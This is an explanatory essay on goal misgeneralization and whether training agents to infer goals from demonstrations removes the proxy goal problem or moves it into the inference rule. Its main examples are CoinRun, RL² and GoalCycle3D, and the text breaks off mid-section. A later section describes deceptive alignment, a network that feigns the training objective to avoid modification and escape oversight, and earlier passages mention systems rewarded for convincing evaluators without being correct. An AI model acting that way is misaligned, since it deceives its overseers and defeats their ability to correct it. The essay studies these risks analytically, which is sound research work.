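# Does training an agent to infer goals remove the proxy goal problem or move it?

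## Proxy goals, and agents trained to read their goal from context

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights (the numbers inside its neural network) so that it collects more reward. Designers use the reward to express a goal, but two different goals may earn the same reward in the situations that training contains. A *proxy goal* earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior in new situations, so an agent that has learned one can seem faultless until its surroundings change.

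One proposed solution to the proxy goal problem is to train an agent on many tasks, for many different people or programs, instead of for a single goal, so that it learns to infer what someone wants in each case from demonstrations, feedback or instructions. Critics start from the same experiments as proponents but suspect that this training only moves the proxy goal from one part of the agent to another.

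### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin brings a reward. A generator can produce any number of levels.

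In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels of this kind, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level, and it was apparently easier to learn.

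An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it fairly often, because the coin tends to be in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a policy that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got the coin 55.50% of the time, and an ordinary trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. Raw coin counts therefore overstate how well an agent pursues the coin, and Langosco and colleagues likewise compared their agent with a policy that treats the coin as invisible.

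It was hard even to identify which proxy the agent had learned. The training algorithm used an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The experimenters then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic, it should have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through in all 114 cases. The actor and critic had learned different proxies in the same training run, even though the reward was correct.

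When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. Those levels are *distinguishing cases*, situations in which the intended rule and a proxy lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, the total reward per level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, because failing on every distinguishing level lowers its average score by at most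 $\alpha$.

This shows that the failure can happen, but not how likely it is. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped a great deal. But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using the cheese's usual corner as a guide even when they scattered the cheese around that corner during training. It stopped only once the scattering covered quite a large region.

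The proxy an agent learns depends on more than the reward. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek one or two coloured shapes each and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. These agents tended to favour shape. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Preferences from a first stage of training survived a second stage with a different target. So an agent outside its training situations may act on a fairly consistent ranking of objects that nobody chose for it.

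Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to choose answers by their position, even though every training example was factually correct.

### Neither a loss of ability nor a bad reward

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. Many agents fail in new situations without doing this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a loss of ability. When the same agent was paired with a partner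 that visits the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner, incurring penalties. The distinction matters for safety because the stuck agent scores about zero, while the one following the partner scores far below zero.

Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a calculation. For a path $\tau$ that the agent follows in the new environment, they compare its probability under a mixture of agents that each seek some goal, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$, with its probability under a mixture of "devices", policies not optimized for anything, $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if reward is low and yet $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average. On a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.0674 for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when its starting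 point moved. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is infeasible in large environments. Shah and colleagues use a looser test that works for any learning system, but it also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning. Neither test requires the network to contain an explicit representation of a goal.

A badly written reward is a different fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it goal misspecification and cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, with no gain in correctness. That feedback rewarded the wrong thing, whereas the feedback in CoinRun was always right but was compatible with more than one goal. In practice, the agent's score in the new situation distinguishes the two faults. An agent that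 exploits a bad reward scores well on that reward, while a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the reward that trained it, so rewriting the CoinRun reward would not help.

Failures in real systems can be hard to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which nevertheless gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained too few harmful requests to distinguish "be informative" from "be informative when it does no harm". But the human raters were told to put helpfulness first, and may have rewarded such answers. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

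Correct labels do not remove the ambiguity either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels that are always right. The agent may learn to predict correctness, or to predict what a human engineer would say. The two policies give the same answers on all the training code but different answers on code written to fool the engineer.

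### Meta-training

The proposed solution uses meta-learning, which researchers developed to make learning faster. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of attempts for each new task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) defines meta-learning as drawing general knowledge from a distribution of related tasks so that a model can adapt to a new task from very little data. Some versions adjust the weights slightly for each task, while others keep the weights fixed and adapt through the network's memory. Here, *meta-training* means training an agent over many tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones through its memory, without further changes to its weights.

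*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced an influential method. The name stands for reinforcement learning applied to reinforcement learning, and the loop works as follows.

1. Draw a task at random from a distribution of tasks, for instance a maze with its own layout and its own target.
2. Let the agent play several episodes of that task. At each step its network receives the current observation along with its own last action, the reward that followed, and a signal that marks the end of an episode. The network's internal memory carries over from one episode to the next.
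3. Score the agent on the reward it collected over all these episodes together.
4. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to change the weights so that this combined score rises.
5. Wipe the memory, draw another task and start again.

The agent learns to explore mainly because it is trained on its combined score across episodes. Looking around in the first episode loses a little reward, but the agent earns it back in the next if it remembers what it found. The weights change slowly over thousands of tasks and come to store a learning procedure, while the memory changes quickly and stores what the agent has found out about the current task. The agent can therefore still learn after training, even if the designer freezes the weights.

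In small mazes, the best of Duan and colleagues' agents took 52.4 steps on average to reach the target in its first episode and 39.1 in its second. It sometimes forgot where the target was, though, and results varied considerably between training runs. They also tried bandit problems, in which a player must find the best of several levers with unknown odds. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, the agent averaged 83.5 wins, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method statisticians designed for this problem, and 49.9 for random play. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7, which is still close for a learned procedure.

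The same scheme works on language models, whose memory is the text in their context. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained open Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played each game instance three times with the full record of its earlier attempts in its context, and its reward was the number of successes. They then tested it on two games not used in training, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's success rates on the third attempt.

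| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Trained on the same games, one episode at a time | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Meta-trained across three episodes | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The model in the middle row saw the same games, but its reward never depended on using one attempt to improve the next, and on Mastermind it ended up slightly worse than the model it started from. However, the meta-trained model learns the layout of a maze or the digits of a code from its record, while the prompt states the goal. To train an agent to infer goals, the designer must also hide the goal and let the agent learn it from someone.

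### Goals, principals and context

That somebody is the *principal*, the person or program whose goal the agent should serve. Write $E$ for the environment and $g$ for the goal, with a reward function $R_g$ that scores how well the agent's behaviour serves it. The principal knows $g$ and the agent does not. The agent sees the *context* $c$, which is whatever it observes about the current task. How a principal's goal shows up in the context depends on the principal, so write $c \sim P(\cdot \mid g, E)$: principal $P$, wanting $g$ in environment $E$, produces $c$ with a certain probability. The agent is a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, c)$, which chooses an action $a$ from the current state $s$ and the context, with weights $\theta$. Meta-training looks for the weights that maximize

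$$\mathbb{E}_{(E,g,P)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(\cdot\mid g,E)}\big[\text{return of } \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s,c) \text{ in } E \text{ under } R_g\big],$$

where $D$ is the *training distribution*, the range of tasks, environments and principals met in training, with their frequencies. The designer needs to know $g$ during training in order to compute the score. The original CoinRun agent is the special case with a single goal and no context, a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$.

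Context comes in several kinds. A demonstration shows the agent how the principal, or an expert acting for the principal, performs the task. Rewards are numbers the agent receives while it acts, as in RL². A correction is the principal's reaction to something the agent has just done, such as stopping it or undoing its work. An instruction states the goal in words. In practice, these kinds mix, and the context usually grows during the task.

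The agent must determine from the context $c$ which goal to pursue. Some designs do this explicitly, by estimating a reward function from the context and then planning to maximize it. RL² trains a network to do both implicitly. In either case, the agent learns an *inference rule*, a mapping from context to the goal it pursues.

### What the cure promises

Suppose a designer rebuilds CoinRun along these lines, with the coin lying anywhere in the level. Half of the training principals want the coin, the other half want the character to reach the exit, and each gives a demonstration before the agent plays. A policy that always runs right serves the exit principals perfectly but fails the coin principals whenever the coin is out of its way, and a policy that always chases the coin has the opposite problem. No fixed goal earns full reward any more, so training pushes the weights towards a policy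 that consults the demonstration. In presenting RL², Duan and colleagues argue more generally that as long as different tasks call for different strategies, the agent has to act on its belief about which task it is in, and so has to use all the evidence it has received.

An ideal reader of demonstrations would apply Bayes' rule, $P(g \mid c) \propto P(c \mid g)\,P(g)$. A demonstration on an old-style level, with the coin beside the exit, is equally likely under both goals, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged. When the coin is elsewhere, if someone running for the exit collects it by accident 55.50% of the time (the figure from above) and someone who wants the coin always gets it, one demonstration that ends with the coin in hand raises the probability of "coin" from one half to $1/(1+0.555)$, or about 64%. Three such demonstrations raise it to about 85%. A single demonstration in which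 the principal walks back to the left to fetch the coin makes "coin" almost certain, and one in which the principal leaves the coin behind rules out "coin".

On this view, the weights hold a way to infer the goal instead of a single goal that might be wrong. An ambiguity, such as whether the goal is the coin or the exit, can wait until the agent meets the principal it is working for. The principal need not retrain the agent or know how it works. One demonstration on a level where the coin and the exit are in different places should be enough.

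## The argument that the problem returns one level up

One demonstration is enough only if the agent interprets demonstrations as the ideal reader does. Meta-training rewards the agent for serving the right goal on the training tasks, not directly for interpreting demonstrations that way. A network could therefore earn the reward by interpreting its principals in some other way that happens to give the same answers on those tasks. Critics therefore expect the fault that made the CoinRun agent run past the coin to reappear in the agent's rule for inferring goals.

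1. Training scores what the agent does, not the inference rule that led it to do so.
2. On the training distribution, several inference rules earn the same score, or nearly the same.
3. Which of these rules the network learns depends on the learner's biases: its architecture, its training algorithm, the order of its tasks, and chance.
4. Nothing guarantees that these biases favour the rule the designer intended.
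5. So the agent may learn an inference rule that is itself a proxy, one that agrees with the intended rule in training and parts from it with a new principal or in a new place.

Designers want the agent to learn *intent inference*, a rule that tracks what the principal wants, including when the principal's behaviour is a poor guide to it. The argument shows only that the agent may learn a different rule, not how likely this is.

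### Several rules, one score

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, express the point about scoring in two equations. They consider a network that itself searches for actions that do well on some internal objective, which they call the mesa-objective (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). If the network searches perfectly, then

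$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\rm base}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\rm mesa}(\pi\mid\theta)\big].$$

Here $O_{\rm base}$ is the objective that training rewards, $O_{\rm mesa}$ is the objective that the network pursues, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that results from the weights $\theta$. Training affects the mesa-objective only through the policy, so if two mesa-objectives produce the same behaviour in training, the reward does not favour either.

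This holds even when the training environment contains enough information to tell the objectives apart. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does. The reward comes when the lamp lights, so an observer could work out from the delay that the reward is for the light, not the button press. But an agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

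Shah and colleagues give a more general account that does not assume any internal search. A designer wants some function from inputs to outputs and chooses among candidates $f_\theta$ by their score $s(f_\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\rm train})$ on the training data. Misgeneralization can occur when two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, give functions $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$ that both score well on $\mathcal{D}_{\rm train}$ but behave differently on the test data $\mathcal{D}_{\rm test}$. Which one the designer gets depends on the model's biases and on accidents such as the random starting weights. In reinforcement learning, the input can be the agent's whole history of observations. The account therefore covers a goal-inferring agent, which takes the current state and the context as input and outputs an action. The two settings may differ in the goal or in how the network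 gets from the context to a goal.

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent learned to prefer shields to apples even though only apples had earned it rewards. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. This preference reduced its reward only slightly in 25-step episodes, so training left much of the preference in place.

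The learner's biases may favour proxies. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a proxy saves work, because an agent that holds the intended objective must work out in each situation which things serve it, and may get this wrong. If training builds a good proxy into the weights, the agent can spend its effort on planning instead. Their analogy is that a child does not have to deduce that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing, because the pain is enough. Training history also matters. When Brown and Young trained agents on two goals that shared a colour or a shape, the agents came to value the shared feature, which limited how much they came to value whatever was new in the second goal. Training on the same two goals in the reverse order could significantly change the agents' final preferences.

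None of this shows that the agent will learn a proxy. Hubinger and colleagues say there is no complete theory of what makes a learned objective match the intended one, and their argument about saved work is informal. Still, the argument gives some reason to worry about inference rules that rely on easy cues, such as the principal's position, because working out what the principal wants may require a model of the principal's beliefs, habits and mistakes.

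### A principal who makes a detour

Suppose an agent delivers parcels in an office building. In each episode, its principal wants a parcel taken to one of ten rooms and shows the agent which one by walking there first. The agent earns 1 for reaching the right room and loses 0.05 for every step. In training, every principal walks straight to the room, which takes four steps, so a perfect delivery earns 0.8.

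The inference rules "pursue what the principal wants" and "go where the principal goes" both earn 0.8 on every episode, so further training on these principals will not distinguish between them, however many rooms the building has.

A principal stops at the kitchen for coffee on the way to the target room. An agent that pursues what the principal wants walks straight to the room and earns 0.8, while an agent that goes where the principal goes visits the kitchen first, takes twelve steps and earns 0.4. Another principal sets off for the same room but stops in the kitchen to answer a phone call and never gets any further. The second agent then delivers the parcel to the kitchen.

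The designer can put detours into training, but a few may not be enough. Suppose 5% of training principals stop for coffee on the way. An agent that follows them loses 0.4 in each of those episodes, or 0.02 on average. Inferring intent is harder, so suppose a network still learning to do it misreads 3% of all demonstrations and walks four steps to the wrong room. Each mistake earns −0.2 instead of 0.8, so the average loss is 0.03. The follower scores better until detours exceed 7.5% of training or the other agent's error rate falls below 2%. These figures are invented, but the comparison holds generally. Training favours intent inference when a proxy loses more on the cases that distinguish the two than the other agent loses by misreading intent. A more capable network should misread less often, so it should need fewer detours. With no detours at all, even an agent that inferred intent perfectly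 would only match the follower's score.

The agent also needs evidence that a detour is not part of the task. The principal might stop at the kitchen to collect a key that the agent will need, and a single demonstration cannot show whether the stop is part of the task. If three demonstrations all end in the same room and only one goes through the kitchen, that is strong evidence that the stop is not required. So a designer who wants the agent to infer intent has to supply principals whose behaviour is misleading, along with enough context for a careful observer to infer the goal correctly.

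### Agents that see no reward

The office agent sees no reward while it works, whereas an RL² agent that receives rewards in its context can in principle notice that it has inferred the wrong goal and change course. In *What is inner alignment?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike considers an RL² agent whose observations do not include rewards. The total reward still drives the changes to the weights in training, but there is no reward when the agent is in use. To do well, the network has to learn which observations go with reward, which means building its own representation of the reward function, usually one that nobody can easily find or inspect. Leike calls the agent inwardly misaligned if this implicit reward function does not match the desired one on the task at test time.

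His simplest example is a bandit problem in which pulling a lever returns a list of numbers $o$ instead of a reward. The reward is $r = f(o)$ for a fixed function $f$, and the agent never sees $r$. Over many bandits, the network learns an approximation of $f$, which it uses to evaluate new levers. If the test levers produce a different range of numbers, the approximation may be inaccurate for them, and the agent will then skilfully look for the wrong levers.

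A small example shows that training on more tasks need not help. Each lever returns two numbers, and the true reward is the first, $f(o_1,o_2)=o_1$. If the two numbers are equal on every training lever, a network that has learned $o_2$ earns as much as one that has learned $o_1$. At test, the agent meets one lever that returns $(1,0)$ and another that returns $(0,1)$, and the network that learned $o_2$ picks the worthless one every time. This would happen after a hundred training bandits or a million, as long as the two numbers agreed on all of them. Here $f$ corresponds to the inference rule. The agent adapts well to changes in which lever is best, but the way it judges levers stays fixed in the weights.

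Leike's other main example is a language model given a few-shot prompt, a list of worked examples from which the model must infer what the user wants. The prompt is a small task with a few episodes already played. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to make the model better at following such prompts, the model may then misunderstand the goal of a new prompt and plan well for the wrong goal when it writes its answer.

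Shah and colleagues observed something close to this, without the reinforcement learning, in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a user asks for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, and the computer asks for each unknown and then answers. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it tended to ask a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt also instructed it to provide the value once all the variables were known, so the intended behavior was fairly clear. But every example contained questions, and the model behaved as if its goal was to ask at least one and then answer. The person writing the examples cannot easily guess which accidental pattern the model will pick up, because that depends on the model's existing biases.

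### An internalized goal and a pointer to a goal

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the training objective can get into a network. In *internalization*, the training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's own objective matches the training objective. In *modelling*, the network gets information about the training objective through its inputs and adds it to its model of the world. A network can model the objective without pursuing it, just as a person can know what an employer wants without caring about it. The network must also gain an objective that "points to" this knowledge, so that it pursues whatever its model of the training objective contains. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network corrigibly aligned.

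The original CoinRun agent had no context from which to infer a goal, so it could only internalize one, and it internalized the wrong one. The goal-inferring agent is designed to get the particular goal, such as "the coin" or "the exit", from a demonstration, while its weights are supposed to hold a pointer to that goal, something like "whatever this principal wants". The demonstration doesn't supply the pointer, so training has to build it into the weights in the same way that it built "go right" into the CoinRun agent, through reward on a limited range of cases. The agent can therefore learn the wrong pointer. For example, "where this principal goes" also picks out a different target for each principal and adapts from one demonstration, but it is a proxy for what the principal wants.

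Pointers still have some merit. Hubinger and colleagues note that a pointer can have a shorter description than a whole goal, because the environment provides the rest. A designer then has one short thing to get right and can test it on many different goals. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger also suggests that a slightly wrong pointer might correct itself. In an example he takes from Buck Shlegeris, God selects people for how well they follow the Bible. Jesus already shares God's aims, while Martin Luther looks in the Bible to find out what he should do. If Luther is slightly mistaken about how to use the Bible, reading it may correct him.

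Mark Xu uses the same illustration in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's weights), but he is more pessimistic because he thinks it is difficult to point robustly at the Bible. Which of them is closer to the truth for a goal-inferring agent depends on the error, which is easy to correct in context only if the agent's inference rule takes in the kind of evidence that would correct it. If the agent has roughly the right idea of the principal's wishes but gives too much weight to demonstrations, the principal can correct it by saying "don't copy me, just take it to the office", but that won't help if the agent attends only to where the principal walks.

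The third figure in the illustration is Blaise Pascal, who cares about something else but follows the Bible because he expects God to judge him by it. This is *deceptive alignment*: the network knows the training objective and serves it only so that training does not change its own, different objective. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it. The network must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, know that it is being selected and roughly for what, and expect the threat of modification to end. An agent trained to model what principals want may be closer to the second condition than a CoinRun agent is, though it would still need to know that it is in training. Xu argues that we should expect deception by default, because many goals could lead a network to it and few count as proper pointers. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*,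 replies that the network would need to value what it could achieve after escaping oversight more than everything it could achieve before. Wheaton argues that such a long-term goal is unlikely to arise in the initial training of language models, which is so long that a network aware of its situation should expect much more oversight. These arguments concern hypothetical networks, whereas the detour can occur without deception if a rule was good enough in training.

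### Whether the argument proves too much

Someone might object that the five steps apply to anything a machine learns. A network trained to recognize cats may have learned to recognize sofas instead, and the argument still works if "inference rule" is replaced with "cat detector". An argument that counts against every learned function gives no special reason to distrust agents that infer goals. Shah and colleagues consider a similar objection, based on the no-free-lunch theorem, that nobody can guarantee complete robustness in any learning system.

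The objection is right that the argument does not show a goal-inferring agent must have a proxy problem. Shah and colleagues say that their account does not predict whether training will produce the intended goal or a proxy, only that either can happen.

But a possibility is enough to counter the claim that meta-training removes proxy goals by its nature, on the grounds that no fixed goal earns full reward. The inference rule is also learned and is the same for every task, so it could itself be a proxy. The comparison with cat detectors also leaves out the consequences of the errors. A network that mistakes a sofa for a cat produces a wrong label, whereas an agent that misreads its principal goes on acting competently for a goal nobody gave it, as did the agent that followed its partner through the coloured spheres in the wrong order.

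The usual fix for a bad cat detector is more varied data, and it often works for goals too. In Monster Gridworld, an agent trained on 100-step episodes met situations with no monsters left and behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. In that case the designers knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that some features stay fixed throughout training because nobody thinks of them as features. They imagine an assistant that arranges Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she likes to meet friends in restaurants. It has plenty of evidence about Alice, but all of it comes from before the pandemic, so it may learn to book restaurants rather than whatever meeting places she prefers. When the pandemic comes and she asks for a video call, it tries to persuade her to have lunch at a restaurant.

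The general argument that the problem returns one level up becomes worrying only when someone can name a simple inference rule that scores well on a realistic training distribution and show that trained agents adopt it. Obvious candidates are following the principal, copying the principal's actions, and learning the quirks of one set of principals.

### Retraining with a reward that people trust

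Leike accepts that inner misalignment can happen but thinks simple techniques can deal with it. If the agent meets new tasks, and people have a reward function they trust on those tasks, they can retrain the agent on them. Finding a reward function that people can trust is the problem of *outer alignment*, which designers have to solve anyway. On this view, the proxy in the inference rule is a nuisance but not an additional problem.

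He attaches three conditions. People need reliable ways to evaluate what the agent is doing, they need to detect when its situation has changed, and where the stakes are high the agent has to explore safely until it has been retrained. He also notes that the agent itself can cause the change, as when an agent plays board games with people who make up their own rules. If it is rude, some players leave, and those who stay may invent games with winning conditions that it misunderstands. Retraining then has to keep up with a change that the agent is causing.

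Hubinger gives the main counterargument in the AXRP interview. He argues that even if an agent never stops training, each new situation is a test, because the agent acts before anyone can correct it. Retraining therefore adds a way to recover from mistakes but does not prevent them. A parcel left in the kitchen is easy to recover from, but Hubinger worries about mistakes so bad that no correction can follow.

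Retraining has a further drawback for an agent that infers goals. The designer knew every principal's goal in meta-training, but in use the principal is a new person whose $R_g$ nobody has written down, which is why the designer wanted an agent that infers it. Getting a trusted reward on the new range of tasks therefore means asking new principals whether the agent served them well, often enough to retrain it and carefully enough to trust their answers. People may well be able to do this, and it is easier to recognize a good delivery than to specify one. But meta-training was attractive because one demonstration was supposed to replace retraining. Leike's reply makes the remaining problem manageable where errors do little harm and principals can judge results, but it gives up part of that advantage.

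### Three possible verdicts

Whether inferring goals solves the proxy problem is a question about how much goes wrong, and that can be made fairly exact. Let $D'$ be the range of environments, goals and principals that the agent meets in use. Some contexts are ambiguous for anyone, so the fair standard is the ideal reader, given the same context $c$ as the agent. The agent's loss is the average amount by which it falls short of that reader,

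$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(E,g,P)\sim D'}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P(\cdot\mid g,E)}\big[V_{\rm ideal}(g,E,c)-V_{\rm agent}(g,E,c)\big],$$

where $V$ is the return under $R_g$. Write $L_{\rm inf}$ for the loss of a goal-inferring agent and $L_{\rm fix}$ for the average loss of agents that each train on one fixed goal, tested on that goal in the same new environments.

The proxy problem is *removed* if $L_{\rm inf}$ is close to zero, even for kinds of principal not seen in training. It has *moved* if $L_{\rm inf}$ is about as large as $L_{\rm fix}$, or larger, with the errors now coming from the inference rule. It has *moved and shrunk* if $L_{\rm inf}$ is well below $L_{\rm fix}$ but clearly above zero.

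An experiment has to check that an agent does badly because it has the wrong goal, not because it lacks the ability to do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for fixed goals by writing a separate reward function for the proxy, which they never used in training. In a maze where the cheese usually lay in one corner, this function gave a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reached that corner. They scored the trained agents with this function on distinguishing levels and concluded that the agents had kept enough ability to pursue the proxy. For an inference rule, the equivalent would be to score the office agent on how closely it retraces the principal's steps when the principal makes a detour.

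The claim that training an agent to infer goals removes the proxy goal problem is the hardest to support. One piece of evidence would be an agent that serves principals well when their habits differ in kind from those in training, including principals who make mistakes, hesitate or change their minds. Testing in 100 rooms after training in 10 would provide little evidence if every principal still walked straight to the target. Because no finite set of tests covers every proxy, the case for removal would also need a reason why any rule that scores well in training must track intent. Theorems about training on a broad enough range of tasks are meant to provide one.

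An agent that pursues a proxy for the principal's goal with undiminished skill, and does not improve when given more context, would be evidence that the problem has moved. If the agent still goes to the kitchen after five more demonstrations, and only retraining helps, then the designer has the CoinRun problem again with more expensive training.

If the problem has become smaller, a correction in context should fix most errors, and the loss should fall steadily as training includes more kinds of principal, even on kinds left out of training. Shah and colleagues suggest varying features at test time that stayed fixed in training and measuring what fraction lead to a misgeneralized goal. Comparing this fraction with the one for fixed-goal agents would show whether inferring goals had lowered it. But a low fraction does not always mean a low loss. A goal-inferring agent may serve many more people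 than a fixed-goal agent does, and its rare errors may do more harm, so the few worst cases should be examined separately from the average.

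## Following whoever is present

Following the principal is one of the simplest inference rules an agent could learn. The agent described earlier, which followed its partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order, learned something very close to it. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, say they did not design this example, which came from earlier work on agents that learn from others. Researchers often build an environment to bring out a proxy goal, so one that turns up unplanned is better evidence that ordinary training can produce it. But a single agent is little evidence of how often this happens.

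### A hidden order

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, built an environment called GoalCycle3D to study what they call cultural transmission, in which one individual picks up knowledge by watching another and keeps it after the other has gone. Each episode takes place on a square patch of bumpy ground between 16 and 37 metres wide, with coloured spheres and obstacles to walk around or jump over. The program draws a cyclic order of the spheres at random and does not show it to the agent, which earns reward by repeatedly visiting the spheres in that order until the episode ends.

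The first sphere the agent enters always earns +1. After that, the next sphere in the order earns +1, a wrong sphere earns −1, and going back into the sphere it has just left earns nothing. After a wrong sphere, the agent continues as if that sphere were its first. Following the order in reverse earns the same rewards. There are $(n-1)!$ ways to arrange $n$ spheres in a cycle and two of them are correct, so an agent that picks an order at random has a $2/(n-1)!$ chance of being right. That is 1/3 for four spheres, 1/12 for five and 1/60 for six.

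The penalties are very informative. A player who knew the rules and remembered the result of every move could find the order of four spheres with at most one penalty, and of five spheres with at most three. But an untrained network does not know the rules. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained agents alone, the agents learned to avoid penalties by staying away from the spheres altogether.

A partner makes the task much easier. In training, the partner is the expert, a scripted bot that receives the correct order and follows it. The agent senses the world through a 14 by 14 grid of rays. Each ray gives the type and distance of the object it hits, and the colour if the object is a sphere. The agent also receives its own last reward. Human players see a running score above every character, but the agent's rays don't detect these scores, so it can judge a partner's choices only by making the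 same ones and seeing what happens.

The designers are the principal here, not the expert, and they want the agent to visit the spheres in the rewarded order. The expert's path is part of the context. Both that path and the agent's own rewards are evidence about the order, and an agent with the intended inference rule would use both.

### How the agent learned to learn from a partner

The best agent, MEDAL-ADR, is named after its components. It has a memory like that of an RL² agent and trains alongside the expert. *Expert dropout* removes the expert and brings it back at random, so the agent benefits from remembering the order. An *attention loss*, an extra training signal, pushes the network to predict where the expert is. This loss does not reward following, and the agent doesn't need it after training. *Automatic domain randomization* widens the range of training worlds as the agent improves.

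Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the ingredients one at a time. Without the expert, the memory or the attention loss, the agent scored zero. Without the attention loss, it treated the expert as part of the background. Without expert dropout, it learned faster at first but could not continue once the expert left. When the agent trained on the same range of worlds in no particular order, it transmitted about half as well in complex worlds as an agent whose worlds gradually became harder.

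To measure transmission, they compared the agent's score with the expert present throughout ($A_{\rm full}$), present for the first half ($A_{\rm half}$) and absent ($A_{\rm solo}$), relative to the expert's own score $E$:

$$CT=\frac{\tfrac12\,(A_{\rm full}+A_{\rm half})-A_{\rm solo}}{E}.$$

An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves scores about 0.75, because it earns the expert's full score in one condition and half of it in another. One that follows and still remembers after the expert leaves scores about 1.

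In a small, empty world with four spheres and no widening of the range, CT climbed to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, then towards 1 as it learned to remember. Then it fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The later, peer-reviewed version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), describes this last phase as experimentation, in which the agent tried orders for itself, worked out the right one and then ran it more efficiently than the expert. This matters for the anti-expert test because it shows that training of this kind can produce a network that acts on its own penalties.

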